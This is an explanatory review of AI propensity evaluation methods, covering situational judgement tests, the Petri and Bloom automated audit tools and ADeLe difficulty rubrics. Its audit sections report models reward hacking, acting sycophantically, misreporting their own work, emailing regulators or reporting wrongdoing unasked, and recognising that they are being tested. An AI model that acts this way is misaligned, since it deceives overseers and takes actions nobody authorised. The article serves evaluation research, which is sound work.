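When at least eight of the ten people chose the same action, the strongest models still recommended the other action in up to 15–20% of scenarios. They did worst where agreement was between 80% and 90%. In that range, models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance. Three of the disagreements were:

| User's dilemma | People's choice | Model's advice |
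|---|---|---|
| A cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, but the user has not checked their savings or work schedule | Wait (100%) | Grok 4: book now |
| A manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team | Hide the fear (90%) | Claude Sonnet 4: admit it |
| A colleague is spreading lies about the user in an office that dislikes conflict | Confront the colleague (80%) | Gemini 3 Flash: let it go |

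Grok's advice seems careless, but Claude's is harder to call a mistake, since some experienced managers would agree with it. The human majority is a useful guide to ordinary opinion, but it doesn't determine which advice is correct.

Ten raters are also too few to establish a consensus in any one scenario. If the population were evenly divided, at least eight of ten raters would still choose the same action 11% of the time. If the true split were 65 to 35, at least eight would side with the majority 26% of the time. Some apparent failures therefore probably occur in scenarios where people have no strong consensus, especially in the 80–90% group.

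When people disagreed, models tended to give more uniform advice. Because a single model asked 20 times would naturally vary less than ten different people, Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models from different series. These models still agreed with one another more than people did. If millions of users ask about the same dilemma, they may all hear the same side of it, even if they use different chatbots.

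### Advice compared with self-ratings

The team also had models rate their agreement with the original recommendations from 1 to 7. They compared these ratings with the advice in scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed, to avoid cases where one option was obviously better.

All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsivity, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is less serious than it sounds, because how often a model recommends the impulsive action depends partly on how attractive Gemini made that action when writing the scenarios. A generally cautious model could still recommend the impulsive action in 55% of scenarios if the opportunities were unusually tempting.

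Comparing models with one another avoids this problem because every model received the same scenarios. Self-ratings were again a poor guide to which models gave more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably predict more advice in line with it, and for several traits the relationship was negative. Both the statements and the scenarios concerned advice to other people, so the mismatch does not come from comparing a model's self-image with its advice.

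STAR lacks the kind of human check that Song and colleagues carried out. Its raters chose between actions but did not rate their agreement with the statements. People who endorse planning ahead in general might also choose the year of travel when the scenario makes it sound appealing. Without comparing people's ratings with their choices, it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch is specific to language models.

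### What remains of the original scale

All three designs keep the names of established constructs, but they preserve different parts of the questionnaires behind them.

| | TRAIT | Value Portrait, as Song and colleagues use it | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the items | 71 questionnaire items, expanded by GPT-4 | Real queries with replies by GPT-4o | 155 of 260 questionnaire statements |
| Evidence linking items to the construct | Two psychologists checked 200 questions | Correlations with human questionnaire scores | Three people checked every scenario |
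| What the model does | Chooses one of four answers | Assigns a probability to each set reply | Writes a short reply recommending one action |
| Scoring | Fixed key | Arithmetic | A judge model identifies the action |

STAR is the easiest to trace back to a questionnaire because each scenario corresponds to one statement. But dropping 105 statements removed much of what questionnaires cover about feelings, physical reactions and abilities. The traits also changed meaning. An impulsive person can still give cautious advice, so STAR's impulsivity score describes what a model recommends to others. That matters for a chatbot that gives advice, but it is weak evidence about whether the same model would delete files without checking when it works on its own.

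Value Portrait keeps the ten values and five traits but none of the original statements. Its queries come from real users, and it has the only links based on what people with different values endorse. However, many of the individual links are weak, and some make little sense to a reader. STAR's links are easy to understand, but they rest on what raters think an action indicates, and that kind of judgement did badly when Value Portrait tested the labels in older datasets.

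None of the designs keeps the human norms of the original questionnaire. STAR's ten human choices per scenario provide a new baseline, but only for those scenarios.

A score from realistic items may still not predict behaviour elsewhere. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports encouraging evidence from another situational judgement test. Models playing different personas answered consistently across runs, and their trait scores predicted results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and EmoBench, which tests emotional intelligence. But both are benchmarks, and a relationship found across personas may not hold across models without personas.

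Like questionnaires, these tests stop after one answer. In STAR, a user who wants to book the trip to Iceland cannot object to the advice, reveal that the money is borrowed, or ask again an hour later.

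## Audits in which one model invents the test for another

In an automated audit, one language model tests another by inventing a situation, playing everyone in it except the target, and adapting to what the target does. The auditor can play a user who argues back, changes the subject or returns with new information. The best-known tool for this is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched in October 2025.

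### How Petri works

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of the behaviour to look for and the kind of situation to create. It might ask whether the target sticks to sensible advice about money when a user who badly wants a holiday disagrees.
2. The auditor reads the seed, makes a plan and sets the scene. For the holiday seed it might invent a user called Maria, write a system prompt for a bank's chatbot, and give the target a tool for looking up Maria's savings.
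3. The target replies or uses a tool. The auditor then writes Maria's next message, or makes up the tool's result, since there is no real bank account. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. By default, an audit lasts up to 30 turns.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, such as sycophancy. It justifies each score in writing and cites particular messages.

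The current version is Petri 3.0. Its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds and 38 judging dimensions, and users can add their own. Anthropic has handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that people will see the results as independent of any AI company. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

For the comparison in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each worked through 181 seeds, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target.

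### Bloom and its validation

Bloom, a tool related to Petri, generates many situations to test for one behaviour, whereas Petri starts with a list of situations and looks for many kinds of behaviour (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). One model expands the researcher's description of the behaviour, and the next stage turns the expanded description into scenarios. An auditor then plays these out with the target, and a judge scores the transcripts. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, runs on Petri's software and has 20 built-in behaviours.

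Nobody knows how often a model flatters people across all its conversations, so Gupta and colleagues had no true rate to compare with Bloom's. They instead used system prompts to give models ten known quirks, such as flattery or defending the moral worth of objects. They hid these prompts from the judge and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its ordinary version. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

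This was a fairly easy test, because the altered model followed the same description of the behavior that Bloom used to test for it. Tendencies that emerge from training are unlikely to match a written description so closely. Some of the differences were also very large. For example, the elicitation rate for defending objects was near zero in the ordinary model and around 70% in the altered one. The experiment is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong, well-described tendency, but weaker evidence that it can rank two ordinary models that differ slightly.

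The team also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Anthropic reports a rank correlation of 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The Claude models had an advantage because the team had refined the judging instructions to correct mistakes those models made.

### What invented tests can do

Generated audits are quick to produce. Gupta and colleagues designed, refined and generated tests of four behaviours in a few days, then ran them on 16 models. Value Portrait and STAR each relied on hundreds of human participants, and Bloom is faster partly because it omits this work. The researcher checks sample scenarios before a large run, but nobody establishes what each scenario measures in people.

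Audits can also show what a model does over many steps. In one study, Anthropic gave models routine office work in fictional organisations whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing. Some models reported it to outsiders without being asked. The researchers then removed one feature of the scenario at a time. Reporting generally fell most when the system prompt no longer gave the model freedom to act independently, and also fell when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Some models reported plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, as wrongdoing. Anthropic suggests that these models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. A questionnaire item about integrity could not have separated these influences.

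Newly invented conversations also reduce contamination but do not rule it out, because Petri's seeds are public and transcripts of past audits may end up in training data. A model trained on many such transcripts could recognise that it is being audited, even if training has not taught it the "right" answer to the new audit.

### The same target under different auditors

The freedom to invent a test also makes the score depend on who invents it. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured this dependence by changing the material available to the auditor. They used Petri to test coding agents, which are models that write and run code with little supervision, for three behaviours:

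- harmful compliance, which means carrying out a harmful request that comes up during ordinary work
- reward hacking, which here means making a project's automatic checks report success without doing the work
- sycophancy, which here means approving a faulty code change because the user insists

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 served as auditors, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets, which made four auditor-target pairs. The auditor received either nothing extra, a real codebase (the files of an existing software project) to draw on, or transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. The team ran about 20 audits for each combination and averaged the scores of three judge models. The average scores for reward hacking were:

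| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The codebase lowered scores in two of the four pairs. In the other two, where GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, scores were already close to the minimum of 1. The transcripts raised scores in all four pairs. These changes are too large to be chance, even with only 20 audits each. When Grok 4.5 audited itself, for example, the 95% interval was 3.7 to 5.9 with neither the codebase nor the transcripts, and 1.1 to 1.7 with the codebase.

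The increase came mostly from the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which auditors received with the transcripts, not the transcripts themselves. When Slater and colleagues gave auditors only the abstract, most of the effect remained. The abstract probably gave the auditor a more specific idea of what reward hacking is. If so, adding that one paragraph changed what the audit measured, even though the official description of the behaviour stayed the same.

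A further experiment supports this reading. The team repeated the audits with five seeds that describe reward hacking in different terms, taken from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026). A library of codebases again lowered scores in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts and abstract no longer raised them. These seeds already specified the kind of task to set, so the abstract may have added little.

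Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. The evidence on harmful compliance is limited because GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked many audits, leaving only two pairs to analyse. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's average sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. A tester would therefore have concluded that DeepSeek was more sycophantic without the codebase, but would have found no clear difference with it, as Grok's average was then only slightly higher.

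### What the score describes

Two audit scores can differ because one test was harder than the other, which cannot happen on a fixed scale, where every respondent gets the same questions. The auditor writes a new test for each target and keeps changing it in response to what the target does. Across the six combinations in the table above, Grok 4.5's average for reward hacking ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, nearly the whole scale, although the model never changed.

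A score from this kind of audit depends on the target, the auditor and the configuration, so reporting it with only the target's name is incomplete. For example, Grok 4.5 scored 4.8 for reward hacking when another copy of Grok 4.5 audited it, with a particular seed, no extra material, 60 turns and three named judges.

Bloom's results also depend on which model acts as the auditor. Gupta and colleagues gave one model the quirk of becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. When Claude Opus 4.1 or most of the other auditors played out the scenarios, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the gap was only about 1 point, so a team that used GPT-5 alone might have missed the quirk.

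Rankings can be steadier than scores. Gupta and colleagues tested four Claude models for self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour their own work when supposed to judge neutrally. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement, to measure how well the rankings agreed across configurations. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, while the order of the other three changed. Large differences between models may therefore hold across setups even when small ones do not.

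Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish Bloom's configuration with every result, and Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before a main study. Publishing the configuration lets researchers repeat a measurement, but it cannot show whether 4.8 or 1.3 better describes Grok 4.5.

### Finding a behaviour and estimating its rate

Petri's developers could reply that they built it to find behaviours, and that an unstable average matters little for that. Gupta and colleagues write that "Petri is for exploration" and "Bloom is for measurement". If a transcript shows a target lying about its work, the target can lie in such a situation, however unusual. Similarly, a tax office that inspects the most suspicious returns catches more fraud than it would by picking returns at random, but it cannot use the share of fraudulent returns it finds to estimate fraud among all taxpayers.

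This reply is convincing for individual discoveries, which anyone can check by reading the transcript. It is less convincing for a low score, since the auditor may have failed to create a situation in which the behaviour would appear. Grok 4.5 seemed almost free of reward hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol audited it with no extra material.

The reply also doesn't cover Bloom, whose main result is a rate, or the charts of average scores that Anthropic publishes for Petri. Anthropic cautions that the Petri scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on a "largely arbitrary" mix of seeds. But the sycophancy results show that even these comparisons can depend on the setup.

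To estimate a rate, researchers would first have to define the population of situations that the rate refers to. If situations of type $s$ make up a share $w_s$ of real use, and the behaviour occurs in them with probability $p_s$, the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

Suppose a model gives in to 60% of insistent users and 2% of all others. A test suite with equal numbers of each would give a rate of 31%. If only one real user in a hundred is insistent, the rate in real use is about 2.6%. The auditor also affects $p_s$ if it pushes harder than real users would. Bloom's auditor normally continues until the behaviour appears or the turns run out, so its results are closer to how often persistent attempts produce the behaviour than to how often ordinary users would see it.

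The estimate would also require many audits. If a behaviour never appears in 20 independent audits, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 audits with no cases.

Audits are often not independent, which raises the number further. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a study of how training data affects later misbehaviour, ran 1,500 Petri audits on each version of a model, with 100 seeds for each of 15 kinds of failure. Scores for the same kind of failure tended to be similar. With $n$ audits in groups of $m$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between scores in the same group, the effective number of independent audits is

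$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce 1,500 audits to the equivalent of about 250. Comparing two versions of a model is easier when both are tested on the same seeds, because differences between seeds largely cancel out. *Alignment Forecasting* could detect a difference of only 0.12 points this way, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.25.

Finally, the researchers would need to know how often the judge is wrong. If the true rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 2% of the other transcripts, the measured rate is 2.9% and about two-thirds of the flagged transcripts are false alarms. Forty hand-scored transcripts are far too few to detect an error rate of 2%.

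### Making invented tests more realistic

These estimates assume that the target behaves in an audit as it would in real use, which is doubtful if it can tell that it is being tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes cut signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Some targets also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less conspicuous and some targets seemed to have missed them. A lower score after such a change therefore does not necessarily mean that the target behaves better.

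A target may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Kissane and colleagues therefore showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit as real. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell audits from real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and codebases raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking.

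Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly in those audits, but codebases lowered most scores when Slater and colleagues reused the same seeds. The two sets of audits used different models and different scoring. When Slater and colleagues applied the original yes-or-no grading to their own audits, the differences were no longer significant, perhaps because yes-or-no grades capture less detail than a ten-point scale.

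It is also unclear why a codebase lowers scores. In the main experiment, judges rated the audits as more realistic in the same two pairs where reward hacking fell. The target may behave better when a task looks real, in which case the earlier scores were too high. Or the codebase may limit the auditor to situations where reward hacking is unlikely, which would make the new scores too low.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduced two further techniques. In *critique refinement*, the auditor drafts several versions of its next move. A copy of the target comments on what makes each draft look like a test, the auditor revises the drafts, and the copy chooses the most realistic one. DISH runs the target inside real software for coding agents, such as Claude Code, so the auditor does not have to imitate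 that software.

The table shows the effect of critique refinement on 149 seeds. The last column refers to Petri's general score for concerning behaviour.

| Target | Realism win rate before | Realism win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

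More realistic audits thus made three models look worse and one look better. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the audits had changed in similar ways for every model, but the models responded differently. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits rarely created situations where it might take them. Opus 4.8 misreported its own work more often in the realistic audits, partly because they involved longer tasks.

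The audits also drifted from their seeds. A judge's rating of how closely they followed the seed, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the others. GPT-5.5's rating fell because only 9% of its feedback comments took the seed's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Realism still improved among audits that stayed close to their seeds. But critique refinement partly replaces the original test with a different one, so the new scores are not simply corrected versions of the old ones.

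Ahlqvist and colleagues spent about as much computing power on longer audits, with 235 turns and many attempts, as on critique refinement. The worst attempt showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement had produced, but it was much less realistic. Long audits are therefore better for finding a behaviour, while realistic ones are a better starting point for estimating how often it occurs.

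Even the improved audits still fall far short of a 50% win rate. DISH raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 in coding audits, but the other four targets reached only 2% or 3%. The subject matter is part of the problem. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests, so an audit about something dangerous may look like a test however well the auditor writes it. To avoid this, Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 ordinary coding sessions from their real opening messages. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still picked the simulated session as the real one less than 20% of the time, whichever of the two techniques the auditor used.

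## Written rubrics that place any task on a common scale

Researchers could compare the results of different audits more fairly if they knew how demanding each test was. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) provides this information for tests of ability by applying a fixed written scale of difficulty to tasks of any kind. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026).

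### Rating what a question demands

The scale consists of 18 rubrics. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life. The other two cover things that make a task harder without requiring more skill. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books or online, and *volume* reflects how long a competent person would take to complete it. Ten easy sums marked as a single question have a higher volume than one sum but need no more skill at arithmetic.

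Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the task needs none of the ability, to 5+, with three example tasks per level. The rows below come from *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a later analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab.

| Level | Spatial reasoning | Knowledge of a science |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copy text from one document to another | None |
| 3 | Predict where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind | High school |
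| 5 | Write assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device | Graduate study or beyond |

The same question can be demanding on one scale and trivial on another. In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

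GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. *ADeLe v1.0*, the project page from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists benchmarks that include law-school admission tests, medical calculations and olympiad mathematics. Each question also has a nineteenth number, *unguessability*, which software calculates from the number of answer options. A question with four options scores 75%, because a random guess is wrong three times in four.

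### Do people agree with the ratings?

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated about 50 questions on each rubric. They then reached a consensus using the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgements after seeing those of the others. Average agreement, measured by $r_{WG}$, was 0.83 among the five people's original ratings and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus. $r_{WG}$ compares the raters' disagreement with what random ratings across the whole scale would produce. Agreeing more than random ratings would is easy on a rubric such as spatial reasoning, where many questions obviously belong at level 0.

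Some disagreements were large. For the question "What are the results of fertilization?", the human consensus rating for applied-science knowledge was 0, while GPT-4o's rating was 4. The human raters may have counted the question as natural science, which has its own rubric.

The results do not depend much on using GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus almost as well, at 0.83, and its ratings were about as useful for predicting which questions a model would get right. GPT-4o's ratings also barely changed when the team shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions.

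### From right answers to an ability profile

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the team takes its results on questions at each level of that rubric. At level 3, for example, they keep only the questions that need level 3 in natural science and no more than level 3 in anything else, so a failure is less likely to have some other cause. They plot the success rate at each level and fit a smooth falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. Doing the same for every rubric gives a profile of 18 numbers.

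A preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B as an example. The model answered 62% of the selected natural-science questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. With many more level-5 questions, the percentage would have fallen below 40%, but the ability would still have been 4.3 because the success rate at each level would have stayed the same.

Researchers can then compare a model's abilities with the demands of a new question. The preprint illustrates this with four dimensions:

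| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The comparison predicts that the model will fail because the question needs level 4 on the second dimension and the model only has level 2. An average benchmark score could not explain the predicted failure.

The method does not completely separate abilities. *Tracking AI progress* describes a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural sciences. The model will probably fail a question that needs level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, because its natural-science ability is too low. But the method counts this as a failure in formal sciences and leaves the question out of the natural-science score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which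 demands tend to occur together in the test questions.

The most capable of the 15 models in the study is OpenAI's o1, and none is newer than early 2025. The profiles are therefore better evidence about the method than about current systems.

*Tracking AI progress* covers 21 models, and the best exceed level 5 on every dimension. The test contains no question rated above 5, so these scores are extrapolations. To fit the curve, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume that success falls to zero, and give it half the total weight. This point hardly affects the score of a weak model, whose success rate has already dropped sharply by level 5. But it largely determines the score of a model whose success rate barely falls between levels 1 and 5.

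### Difficulty that depends on who took the test

ADeLe borrows the idea of setting ability against difficulty from *item response theory*, a standard way of analysing exams. In the two-parameter version, a respondent with ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $a$, the item's *discrimination*, determines how sharply success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. For an ability of 2, a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1, it is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or 82%. A discrimination of 2 would raise it to 95%.

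In item response theory, software estimates respondents' abilities and item difficulties together from a table of who answered what correctly, so nobody has to read an item to decide how difficult it is. An item counts as average if half the respondents get it right, but the same item counts as easy if a stronger group takes the test and nearly everyone gets it right. The respondents' ability scores also depend on the group.

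Exam boards can manage this because human populations change slowly and because the boards can link one year's exam to the next by reusing some questions. The population of language models changes every few months. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies that looked for the main factors behind models' benchmark scores. One found three factors and the other, a few months later, found one, most likely because the studies covered different models.

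Because ADeLe takes difficulty from written rubrics, adding a new model does not change the scores of the old ones. It can also rate a question that no model has attempted, which ordinary item response theory cannot do. The disadvantage is that a rubric measures how demanding a question looks to a rater, while item response theory measures how hard it was for the respondents. For example, people and GPT-4o both rated a question about treating back pain in a cancer patient level 5 for applied knowledge, yet GPT-4o answered it correctly.

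### Predicting success on unseen tasks

A good scale of difficulty should predict which new questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, the team trained a classifier to predict this from the 18 demand levels and unguessability. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

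They compared this with two classifiers that used the text of the question. One used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, which the team trained further for this task. The *Nature* version adds a much simpler comparison, in which GPT-4o rates each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. The averages in the table give more weight to more accurate models. The figures for the two text classifiers are from the preprint.

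| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.838 | 0.811 |
| Question text, read by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 |

On familiar tasks, Llama predicted success as well as the demand levels did, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while training the demand-level classifier took 4 seconds. On new tasks, the demand levels predicted success slightly better, and their predicted probabilities had an average error of about 2 percentage points.

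Both text classifiers did much worse on a harder test, predicting results on a whole benchmark they had never seen. The score for predictions from the demand levels also fell, to 0.747, while the score for the single difficulty rating stayed at 0.699. The 18 rubrics therefore improve on a rough difficulty rating by about 0.11 for new tasks but only 0.05 for new benchmarks, where users would most need a prediction.

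Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure appears to be the AUROC for these models on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), which is not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that needs no training. It converts each difference between ability and demand into a probability, using the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and then averages the probabilities. In the four-dimension example above, the differences of +1, −2, +3 and +2 become 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their geometric mean is 0.52, so the formula predicts a roughly even chance of success on a question that the model seemed certain to fail, because averaging lets strengths make up for a serious weakness. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.757, well below the trained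 classifier on familiar tasks.

### Why tests of reasoning disagree

The demand levels can explain some contradictory claims about whether language models reason. A 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family solves nearly all the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. On the olympiad problems in OlymMATH, it scores 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Researchers have used both benchmarks to test reasoning, but GSM8K is at the low end of the reasoning scales, while the easy olympiad problems are mostly at level 3 and more of the hard ones are at level 4. The model's reasoning ability lies in the range where its success rate falls most steeply as demand rises.

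A benchmark can be harder without requiring more reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a more difficult selection from GPQA, a set of expert science questions, but according to the ratings it mainly demands more knowledge. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and took their failures on larger puzzles as evidence that they could not really reason. Zhou and colleagues found that adding discs mostly increases volume, which gives a model more opportunities to make a mistake even if no single step is harder.

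### Are these the right dimensions?

Zhou and colleagues took most of their ability dimensions from an earlier list based on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research. They chose dimensions that people would understand and that made sense for machines. Other researchers could divide abilities differently, and the prediction results do not show which division is best. Predictions using six of the 19 numbers had an AUROC of 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost the same as predictions using all 19. On familiar tasks, atypicality, volume and unguessability together also reached 0.742, although none of them is a cognitive ability.

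The other dimensions can still be useful, because the most informative six or ten differed between families of models, and a developer who wants to know why a model failed needs more detail than a prediction requires. But successful prediction is only weak evidence that a model has 18 separate abilities. Ratings for abstraction, for instance, correlated above 0.8 with ratings on two other dimensions, so it is hard to tell those abilities apart using the existing questions.

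The questions also cover some dimensions thinly. For example, only about 300 could contribute to the score for modelling other minds. All the questions are text, and the models answered them without tools, so a profile cannot show whether a model would manage a week-long project or recover from its own mistakes. To test these abilities, researchers would need to add suitable tasks and probably new rubrics.

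### When too much and too little both cause failure

Having more of an ability should never make success less likely, but with many propensities, such as risk-taking, it can. Suppose a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model that is too cautious will take the $10, and one that is too reckless will try for the $500.

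Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the ADeLe approach to such cases. Each question has a band of suitable propensity levels, from a lower limit $b_l$ to an upper limit $b_u$. The probability of success is the product of two logistic curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's propensity, $a$ is the slope of the curves, and $A$ adjusts the height of the result. The first curve is close to zero when the propensity is too low, and the second when it is too high. For a band from −2 to 4 with a slope of 1, the probabilities are:

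| Propensity | First curve | Second curve | Product | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| −1.5 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The last column is necessary because the plain product is too low for narrow bands. For a band from 0 to 1, it is only 0.39 at the centre, which would make even a model with exactly the right propensity likely to fail. The adjusted formula therefore uses steeper curves for narrow bands. With $r$ as half the width of the band, the new slope is $a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$, and setting $A = 1/\sigma(a'r)^2$ makes the probability exactly 1 at the centre. At the limits, the probability is still close to 0.5, as in item response theory when ability equals difficulty. If a question has no upper limit, the second curve always equals 1, and the formula becomes the two-parameter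 formula for abilities.

The width of the band depends on how much the model would lose by following its preference. A model that likes red might have to choose between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing $101. Even a slight preference for red would make it choose the wrong pot, so the band is narrow. If the blue pot contained $200, only a strong preference would cause a mistake. If a question has nothing to do with colour, the band has no limits and the answer provides no evidence about the preference.

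### Measuring four propensities

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics from −3 to +3 for four propensities:

- preferring red to blue
- avoiding risk
- extraversion, one of the Big Five, which here means a preference for company over solitude
- *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about

GPT-4.1 used the rubrics to set the limits for each question. The team created about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity, easy enough that a wrong answer should reflect the propensity rather than a lack of ability. Each question has three options. Two appeal to opposite extremes of the propensity, and a model strongly biased in either direction should not choose the third.

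They then gave 12 models seven different system prompts, with instructions ranging from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other. The measured level correlated at 0.9 or higher with the prompted level in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Extraversion was the exception, with only four of the 12 models reaching 0.9 and one, Nemotron, at 0.12. The correlations don't show whether the models below 0.9 ignored the instruction or the questions failed to detect its effect.

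The team also tested the models without any of these prompts. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale, while several others scored near zero. These unprompted scores are more useful for choosing a model, but the high correlations do not validate them. Like the studies that gave models a persona before a questionnaire, the prompting experiment mainly shows that the measurement can detect a tendency the researchers introduced themselves.

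### Do propensities improve the predictions?

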